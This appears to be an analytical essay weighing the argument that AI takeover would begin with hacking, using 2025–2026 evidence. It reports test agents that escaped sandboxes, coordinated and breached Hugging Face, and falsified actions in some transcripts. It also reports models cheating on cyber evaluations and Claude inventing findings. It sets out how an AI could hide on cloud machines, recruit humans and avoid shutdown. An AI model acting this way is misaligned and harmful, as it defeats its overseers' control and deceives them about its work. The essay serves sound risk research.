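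The attack faded for reasons outside the agents' control. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. At least one agent mistook its loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. Later that month, after tracing the attack to its own tests, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away the weights.

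Self-copying played little part in the incident. The group grew because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and the new agents found the board. The incident is strong evidence that agents can work through text and learn from attempts that are easy to repeat, but weak evidence about whether they can spread copies of themselves.

### How far the investigation reached

The independent account comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not question the main model. They did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how extensive the security damage was.

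Another difficulty METR describes was the amount of material. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These copies made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were describing. The investigators could not rule out that the copies had lied. Agents had also falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

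Despite these limits, the intrusion is not in doubt, because Hugging Face detected it independently and OpenAI matched it to its own records. The figures on motives are less reliable because they depend on an AI's interpretation of other AIs' reasoning.

### Objections to the example

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists three mitigating factors: the AI was taking a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual guardrails, and OpenAI may have botched the test environment.

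The missing guardrails included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous uses of a model. OpenAI also left out the instructions and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product set-up could cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is reassuring about agents that customers use, but less so about agents inside AI companies, where developers deliberately switch classifiers off to measure what a model can do. This objection also does not weaken premise 1, because a classifier restrains an ability without removing it.

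The sandboxes were also weak. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls their security "extremely lax" and thinks no security engineer would have let the system run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, considers the hack negligent. Their criticism is fair, since a single shared server let the agents communicate with each other and get out of their sandboxes. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in that server's software and in the systems of Hugging Face, which was a working company and not a badly built test.

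80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes leaks from tests at organisations other than OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. These rates, about 1 in 47,000 and 8%, come from different tests, so comparing them would mean little. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration by an outside evaluator, which fits the critics' explanation. But if careful organisations keep making such mistakes, a takeover argument may reasonably assume that some future sandbox will be weak too.

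John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, tells Hürriyet Daily News that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because the smartest models need huge data centres just to run, and few places could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, replies that an AI could find a way to run on a cloud company's machines, either by paying or by hiding there. Aguirre accepts that the AI would need a large data centre and disputes only that the centre must belong to its developer. The need for large data centres therefore limits where an AI could hide but doesn't make hiding impossible. Thickstun's objection is weaker against hacking itself, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while running on OpenAI's machines. Their dependence on those machines also made them easy to stop.

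Misra also objects that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's findings partly support this. During training, some agents earned rewards by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which made this behaviour more common. OpenAI believes the improvised message boards grew out of training in authorised teamwork. But the ExploitGym instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Misra's explanation is therefore compatible with the worry about misaligned AI. Training had produced behaviour that the developer did not want and had told the agents to avoid, which is close to what AI researchers mean by misalignment.

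Misra's point does count against the idea that the agents were after power. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of algorithms, argues in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026) that agents keep breaking into things because someone has given them a goal and they found a way to reach it by breaking in. If so, hacking requires no unusual motive. An agent that does all its work through computers will run into locked systems while pursuing ordinary goals, and it may already have the means to open them.

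## Why hacking may be mastered before other dangerous skills

AI agents have the means to hack because they work in software, and Premise 2 adds that they may become superhuman at it before they master other dangerous skills. If so, the first AI able to attempt a takeover would be far better at hacking than at running a laboratory or winning over a government, so it would have good reason to begin by breaking into computers. The main argument for this order comes from how developers train models.

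### How checkable success speeds up learning

Developers first train a model to predict text, which mostly teaches it what people have already written down. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. A model can learn things this way that nobody showed it, if some of its attempts succeed and the grader gives those attempts high scores.

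Reinforcement learning works fastest when a program can check success, because people are too slow to grade millions of attempts. Attempts also need to be cheap to run, and developers need a large supply of new tasks, since a model that keeps seeing the same few may simply memorise them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much cheap attempts matter. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task once in every 1,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success to learn from is

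1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63, or 63%.

Someone who rents 1,000 computers can make 1,000 hour-long attempts in an hour, whereas a laboratory with ten benches needs nearly two years to make 1,000 attempts that each take a week.

Breaking into a computer suits this kind of training well. The intruder either reaches the protected data or doesn't, so tests such as ExploitGym can use a hidden flag as proof of success. A developer can copy a real program, plant a weakness in it and restore it within seconds of a failed attempt. But hacking also includes staying hidden for weeks from people looking for an intruder, and a practice environment can reward that only if it contains a realistic defender. The argument for expecting early skill at hacking is therefore stronger for breaking in than for staying undetected.

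### Biology, politics and robotics

| Skill | Can a program check success? | What does an attempt cost? | Can developers generate practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Usually, for getting in; less easily, for staying hidden | Minutes or hours of computing | Yes, by copying and altering software |
| Laboratory biology | Rarely, without a physical test | Materials, equipment and days or weeks | Only in part, because simulations leave much out |
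| Politics | No, since the causes of success are disputed | Months or years, often with no second try | Hardly, because real rivals and publics react in new ways |
| Robotics | Often, with cameras and sensors | Little in simulation, but time and broken parts in reality | Yes, though skills may not carry over to real objects |

Robotics comes closest to hacking in how easily an AI can practice it, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. But the simulation has to match the friction and weight of real things, whereas a practice copy of a program can be identical to the one on a company's server. Politics is the hardest to practice, because although researchers can score persuasion within a single conversation, governing would require an AI to hold a coalition together for years.

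Biology is a more awkward case because, on tests, AI mastered it before hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first saw a model beat people with PhDs on its biology questions in 2024. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024, and the first success on an expert-level task came in 2025. The argument from checkable rewards helps explain the early biology result, since an exam question has a known answer and a program can mark it. The result does not show that a model can get a difficult experiment to work.

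AI might also master some skills as early as hacking that the comparison with biology, politics and robotics leaves out. Programs can check mathematics and ordinary programming too, and AI has advanced very quickly in both. AI development, which Shevlane and colleagues list as a dangerous capability, is at least partly checkable, because a developer can measure whether a change to a model improved its scores. Some of those attempts require large, expensive training runs. Still, an AI might become very good at improving AI at about the same time as it became very good at hacking, and then hacking would not necessarily be the natural first move.

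### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at computer security. In a simple test described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial findings.

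The model found zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic counted thousands more that it considered serious. Outside experts checked 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Other researchers could verify little of this at the time, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret.

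A flaw becomes dangerous when somebody writes an exploit, a program that makes use of it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 and later Mythos Preview on the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in one of the programs that keep cloud customers apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

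Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. One run, which cost under $50, found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is the fairer figure.

Being able to check the results also mattered. Anthropic concentrated on one family of flaws partly because a standard tool can separate real ones from false alarms. Opus 4.6 reported 112 such flaws in Firefox, and all of them were real.

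But Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do any of this. The skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Checkable rewards therefore seem to have improved its hacking indirectly, by making it a better programmer. This strengthens premise 2 in one respect. If hacking skill comes with programming skill, a developer cannot easily delay it, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

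### The attack on HAWK

In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, rather than mistakes in code. The more striking result concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

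Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack halves the effective size of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and no working system used HAWK. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, as Wetmore (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

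A second result was harder to check. The model improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Its first answer was that the task was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to aim higher. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow to carry out, so Anthropic could not test it by running it, as it could with the HAWK attack. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A reinforcement learning system that had to wait a month for each score would learn very little.

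### OpenAI's "critical" threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and Critical is the level above High. A model can reach Critical cyber capability in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

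OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

"Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", since a company may be unable to rule something out merely because its tests are too easy. OpenAI still took the finding seriously. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests Astra discovered two zero-days by itself and combined several flaws to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

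The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware, with less uniform results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any of the challenges Irregular labels elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty may be a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

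A model can reach the Critical level either by finding and exploiting flaws on a large scale or by inventing a strategy, and neither condition requires it to keep itself running afterwards.

### Doubling times

AISI tracks cyber skill with a measure called a time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then works out the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, here 80%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

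2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. A 150-fold increase, from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week, would take nearly five years at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one.

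Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its longest task takes 12 hours and it had no harder ones to give the models.

The doubling time is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The length of the longest horizons is less certain because it depends on those six tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the models comparable but held back the newer ones. In later work across several fields, AISI found that such fixed limits can systematically understate what agents can do.

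Short tasks with one weakness each are weak evidence of whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent must work through. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

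GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

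British officials still took it seriously. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In June, the security agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had warned that AI could outpace current cybersecurity practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

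These skills also spread quickly beyond the leading companies. AISI found that the best models with freely downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the leaders on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. An AI that attempted a takeover might not come from one of the few laboratories that can afford the strictest security.

### When HACCAs might arrive

A HACCA, the highly autonomous kind of agent that would satisfy the first four premises, would need to do more than perform well on a test. Analysts who use the term expect its attacks on well-defended networks to last weeks or months and to match those of a sophisticated criminal group or perhaps an intelligence agency. Besides hacking, it would need to set up the machines it runs on, coordinate its copies, acquire compute and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defences change.

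In March 2026, those analysts suggested, as a reasonable guess, that HACCAs would become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They called this a naive extrapolation, since it assumed that horizons would keep doubling at the rates then published, every 7 months in software engineering and every 8 months in cyber tasks. Both rates now look too slow. AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks has fallen to 4.7 months, and its estimate from METR's software data is 4.2 months. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the cyber doubling time, HACCAs would become feasible between roughly spring 2027 and the end of 2028.

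This arithmetic depends on test tasks resembling the work of a HACCA, and they resemble some of that work much more than the rest. Zero Energy tests planning and intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for days, but they never had to find their own machines, pay for anything or survive a determined attempt to shut them down. So the March estimate looks too late for the hacking half of the definition. There is much less evidence from 2026 about the other half, and those skills are also harder to practise with an automatic grader.

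### Tests and real campaigns

Success in a test may be a poor guide to real-world risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that assessing risk requires measuring a capability and also asking how often attackers would use it and how much harm would follow.

Their best example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get passwords or money. Language models could write convincing phishing messages by late 2022, and many researchers expected a flood of them. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. Another monitoring group saw phishing fall sharply that year after a provider of free web addresses closed. The difficulty of writing the messages had probably never held criminals back.

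Only part of this argument applies to AI takeover. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether human criminals will adopt a tool, and criminals may ignore one that saves them little money. An AI acting for itself does not have to decide whether to adopt its own abilities. The point about bottlenecks still applies, because if the hard part of a long campaign is staying unnoticed or finding hardware, a model that breaks in twice as fast has gained little.

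The events of 2026 partly answer the objection. AISI moved its tests from isolated tasks to whole networks, and success rates still rose. AI agents have also hacked real targets. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. In 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face without any human wanting them to. Agents in AISI's tests also acted against real targets without permission, though the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. None of these cases shows an AI keeping its access for months while skilled defenders hunted for it.

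Test scores can also mislead because models cheat. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it did not use. In a hacking test, however, the shortcut may itself require hacking, so cheating does not always mean the score is too high.

Another doubt is that AI merely speeds up tactics humans already know, and most of the evidence is compatible with this. The flaws Mythos Preview found were new but mostly of familiar kinds, and the AES attack extended a long line of human research. HAWK is the clearest exception, since the model found a route that specialists had missed. But earlier researchers had already proved that the kind of symmetry it used would make an attack possible, though they didn't know whether an attacker could find one. In Zero Energy, the models found routes the designers had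 not intended, which requires some ingenuity but not a new kind of attack.

The doubt about originality matters less because most intruders don't need new methods. Many organisations are vulnerable to methods that have been public for years. An AI that only repeated known tactics, but did so cheaply and without getting tired, could still gather a lot of compute and money. It would have more trouble against the best-defended targets, such as military networks, where defenders have prepared for known tactics.

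### Early, superhuman and decisive

Premise 2 combines a claim about order with a claim about level, and people often add a claim about consequences. The claim about order is that AI becomes good at hacking before it becomes good at other dangerous things. By December 2026, there was strong evidence that AI becomes good at intrusion before laboratory work, politics or robotics, but weak evidence that it does so before AI development.

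Superhuman skill means doing better than the best people, and AI has reached this at some hacking tasks. It has found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, which no human team is likely to match, and it found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. But GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, and nobody has shown that an AI can run a months-long covert operation better than an intelligence agency. A hacking superpower in Bostrom's sense is even further off, since the AI would have to outdo the rest of civilisation combined, including every defender who uses a similar model.

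A skill is decisive if it would be enough to determine whether a takeover succeeds. Whether hacking is decisive depends on what defenders can do and how useful it is to control computers, so testing a model alone can't establish it. An AI could be superhuman at hacking and still fail because it had no safe computers to run on.

Early mastery may even make hacking less decisive. If AI learns to hack long before it can plan a campaign, manage human allies or build anything, the first superhuman hackers will be poorly equipped to use what they steal. People will also have been warned. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and programmers first so that they could repair important software, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme before anyone relied on it. The most dangerous order might be for an AI to learn hacking last, when it already has every other skill it needs.

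## The shortage of skilled people that limits human hacking

Premise 3 in the case for giving hacking a central place is that AI can hack on a large scale without skilled people. How much this matters depends on whether a shortage of experts is what limits human hacking.

### What a serious operation needs from people

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote the book *No Shortcuts* about why states struggle to build military hacking forces. In a summary, *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022), he divides the requirements into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and puts people first.

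Much of the work comes before the intrusion. Attackers have to find out which machines a target uses and who looks after them. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, keeps a database of computers belonging to engineers who run networks around the world. Developers also have to build and test tools. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter inside a network than to find a flaw.

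Once inside a network, attackers may need patience. GCHQ's intrusion into the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom went deeper in several stages during 2010 and 2011. Other staff maintain the servers and accounts used in an attack, and the group usually has to abandon these if the operation fails. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on such infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

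Smeets adds linguists, strategists, lawyers and analysts who know the target's country. He thinks outsiders exaggerate the importance of zero-days, and cites Rob Joyce, who ran the US National Security Agency's hacking unit. Joyce said persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. If so, much of what attackers lack is long hours of careful work rather than brilliant ideas, and AI agents can supply the hours fairly easily.

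### The size of one state's cyber force

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 434 cyber organisations in the American military in *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), with 60,763 military and civilian personnel and 9,501 contractors. About a third of the personnel belong to Air Force communications squadrons, which run and secure the military's own networks rather than carrying out attacks.

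US Cyber Command, which directs the military's main cyber operations, accounts for 14,542 of the personnel and 6,285 of the contractors. They too do a mixture of attack, defence and maintenance, and GAO gives no separate figure for attackers. The total in Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) works out to about two missions for every five of these people. But a mission can be offensive or defensive, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people an attack takes.

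Cyber Command controls a budget of nearly $4 billion and still reports a shortage. Its commander told the Senate in the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that his forces met readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". He described plans for new organisations to recruit, train and keep specialists. Commanders have a reason to stress shortages to the people who fund them, but the plans suggest that money alone had not produced enough experts.

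Smeets counts over 40 states that have publicly set up a military cyber command. Only a few, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively carry out operations, according to Nakayama's review of *No Shortcuts* (2023). A shortage of skilled people would explain this gap, though some governments may have little wish to attack anyone. Smeets argues in *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* that new commands should not expect much help from allies.

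### What follows if skilled labour is the limit

If a shortage of skilled people limits hacking, an AI that can do their work removes that limit. The benefit goes to whoever directs the AI, or to the AI itself if it pursues its own goals.

If AI ended the shortage of experts, how much hacking increased would depend on the next limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyber command has enough experts for 10 operations a year and its leaders have time to approve 15. An unlimited supply of AI experts would raise the total only to 15, because the leaders couldn't approve more. If they could approve only 10, the AI experts would add nothing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's account suggests that phishing may be such a case.

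If a shortage of skilled labour did limit hacking, attacks should increase as AI supplies more of that labour, and there are signs that they have. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The count was 11 per month earlier in the year and averaged 8 per month in 2025. This is weak evidence, because August may have been unusual and defenders may have become better at noticing attacks.

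Defenders are short of skilled people too, and AI can do some of their work. But they face delays that more labour may not remove. Smeets reports that makers of industrial control systems took an average of 150 days to fix a flaw, and their customers can take a long time to install the fix.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people did the rest. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), copies of Claude surveyed networks, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The campaign's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

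Humans chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

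The humans also had to do work that an ordinary team would not. They had to deceive Claude by posing as employees of a security company testing its clients' defences. They had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

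Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five. That rate may not be bad by human standards, since past operations often look messier and less successful than press coverage suggests, according to Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. A low success rate also matters less when each attempt takes so little human time.

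The estimate of 80 to 90% probably overstates how much of the whole operation AI could replace, because it covers only tactical work and leaves out the people who built the system that directed Claude. Anthropic could also see only what passed through its own models, and it found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

### The human share in 2026

By 2026, individuals and small groups were running campaigns that had recently required many skilled operators. Anthropic concludes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. Its main example is a Russian-speaking espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer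 detected it. In the phishing part, the human intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

The same report covers criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

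Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of criminal hacking. But the attackers did not have the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to help them break in. In most of the cyber cases, humans still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

In other campaigns, people did even less. In July, the security company Palo Alto Networks described an attacker who sent an agent a single instruction and let it pick its own targets (UT Austin RSOC, *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*). When the agent judged that one product had too few vulnerable users, it looked for a more popular one. A mistake by the agent gave researchers an unusually complete view of its work.

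In November, Google reported what it believed was the first attack to run entirely without human involvement, Otto writes. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that studied newly released software fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then used those flaws to attack. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was fast but left obvious traces. Google had earlier said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

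Companies disagree about what counts as fully autonomous. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) had already used the phrase in August for a campaign against Taiwanese government systems that ran with "minimal human steering". People built and started the AI systems in these cases, so none of the cases shows an AI that began a campaign for its own purposes.

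Attacks with AI agents have also reached important targets. Switzerland confirmed its first five such attacks in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Four out of five is not a reliable estimate of the success rate, because victims are less likely to notice attacks that fail.

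The campaigns that Palo Alto Networks and Google described both started from flaws in widely used software. This approach requires less knowledge of any one victim than espionage does. An AI trying to get money or compute might use it too, since it could get them from many different victims. But if it needed a particular company's model weights, it would have to attack that company, however well defended it was.

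### Limits that are not labour

An attacker with unlimited skilled labour still faces other limits. The table shows how six of them apply to people directing an AI and to an AI acting for itself.

| Limit | People who direct an AI | An AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a particular target | Still binds, but less | Still binds, but less |
| Access to isolated systems | Still binds | Binds more tightly, unless it has human helpers |
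| Testing on unusual equipment | Still binds | Binds more tightly |
| Legal authority | Binds law-abiding governments | Does not bind |
| Fear of escalation | Binds states | Becomes fear of discovery and shutdown |
| Coordination with other forces | Binds armed forces | Does not bind, but the AI has no such forces |

Knowledge is the easiest of these for an AI to acquire, because much of it is in documents that an intruder can steal. The Russian-speaking group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and within days had worked out its design, parts and suppliers. According to a review of *No Shortcuts* published by American University, operations against chosen targets also need custom tools and care to avoid damage elsewhere. An AI indifferent to bystanders could take less care, although unintended damage might reveal its presence.

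Access is harder when the target has no connection to the internet. For Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic gathered information about the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attackers used that information to update and install the virus. An AI could try to hire or deceive someone into a similar job, but would then depend on a person who might report it.

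The need to test attacks on physical machines also limits an AI. It can practise on a copy of ordinary software, but to know what an attack on a centrifuge would do, it would need real equipment or a very accurate simulation. An AI that only wanted to steal money would rarely have this problem.

Governments need legal authority as well as technical skill to hack. Before Cyber Command disrupted the Islamic State's use of the internet in 2016, lawyers helped write the notification plan, the mission checklist and the authorisation process. An AI acting for itself would not need such permission. The developer's safeguards might restrain it, but a takeover attempt could happen only if at least some of them had failed.

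States also hold back because a victim may retaliate against their territory or networks. An AI has no cities to protect, but it depends on data centres that people can switch off. Early on, it would have at least as much reason as a state to avoid provoking anyone. It would have much less reason if it later had secure hardware of its own.

Armed forces also have to fit cyberattacks into a larger plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), even leading cyber powers struggle to turn hacking into battlefield victories, as Russia did in Ukraine. Smeets gives the example of an American operation that wipes an Iranian oil company's data without changing Iran's foreign policy. An AI acting alone would not have to wait for generals or allies, but it would have no soldiers or diplomats to make use of a successful intrusion, and running more copies of the AI would not provide them.

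## Whether hacking by AI brings increasing returns to scale

How much more hacking an AI could do by running more copies of itself depends on the returns to scale. Economists call returns constant if doubling the effort doubles the result, and increasing if it more than doubles the result. A swarm ten times as large would steal about ten times as much if returns were constant. It would steal more than that if returns were increasing, so a small rogue deployment that got slightly ahead could keep widening its lead over the people trying to contain it.

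Hacking has three possible sources of increasing returns:

- An attacker pays once to discover a flaw and can then use it on many targets.
- Access to one system can open the way into others.
- Captured computers and money can pay for further attacks.

### One flaw, many targets

Suppose an attacker spends F to find a flaw and prepare an attack, and then c on each target. The average cost of attacking N targets is

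(F + cN)/N.

If, for example, hacking has a fixed cost F of $100,000 and an additional cost c of $10 per target, ten targets cost $10,010 each and ten thousand cost $20 each. An attacker with many targets can therefore profit from victims who would not be worth attacking individually.

AI lowers F, the cost of discovering a flaw, which makes hacking more common but removes much of the advantage of being large. If discovery costs only $1,000, ten targets cost $110 each and ten thousand cost $10.10 each. The smaller attacker then pays about 11 times as much per target as the larger one, down from about 500 times. A swarm would gain most from its size on flaws that are still expensive to find.

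Defenders can spread their costs too. A software maker pays once for a patch, a correction to the program, and the patch protects everyone who installs it. Heavy use of a flaw also leads to an earlier patch, because each victim is another chance for someone to notice the flaw. If everyone installs a patch after the first 500 of 10,000 planned attacks, the attacker's cost per target rises from $20 to $210. An attacker can avoid this by using a valuable flaw sparingly, but then loses the benefit of scale.

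### Access that opens further access

Researchers at Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It could take over a WeChat account, read the owner's private messages and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking anything, as Sabin reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026). Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers.

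Small differences in how easily a hack spreads can greatly change how many systems it reaches. In a simple model, each compromised system leads to r others on average. If r is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − r) systems, which is 2 systems for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. An attacker who raises r from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore reaches five times as many systems while less than doubling r. If r is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs short of systems to enter. Defenders who lower r slightly can likewise greatly reduce the number of systems compromised.

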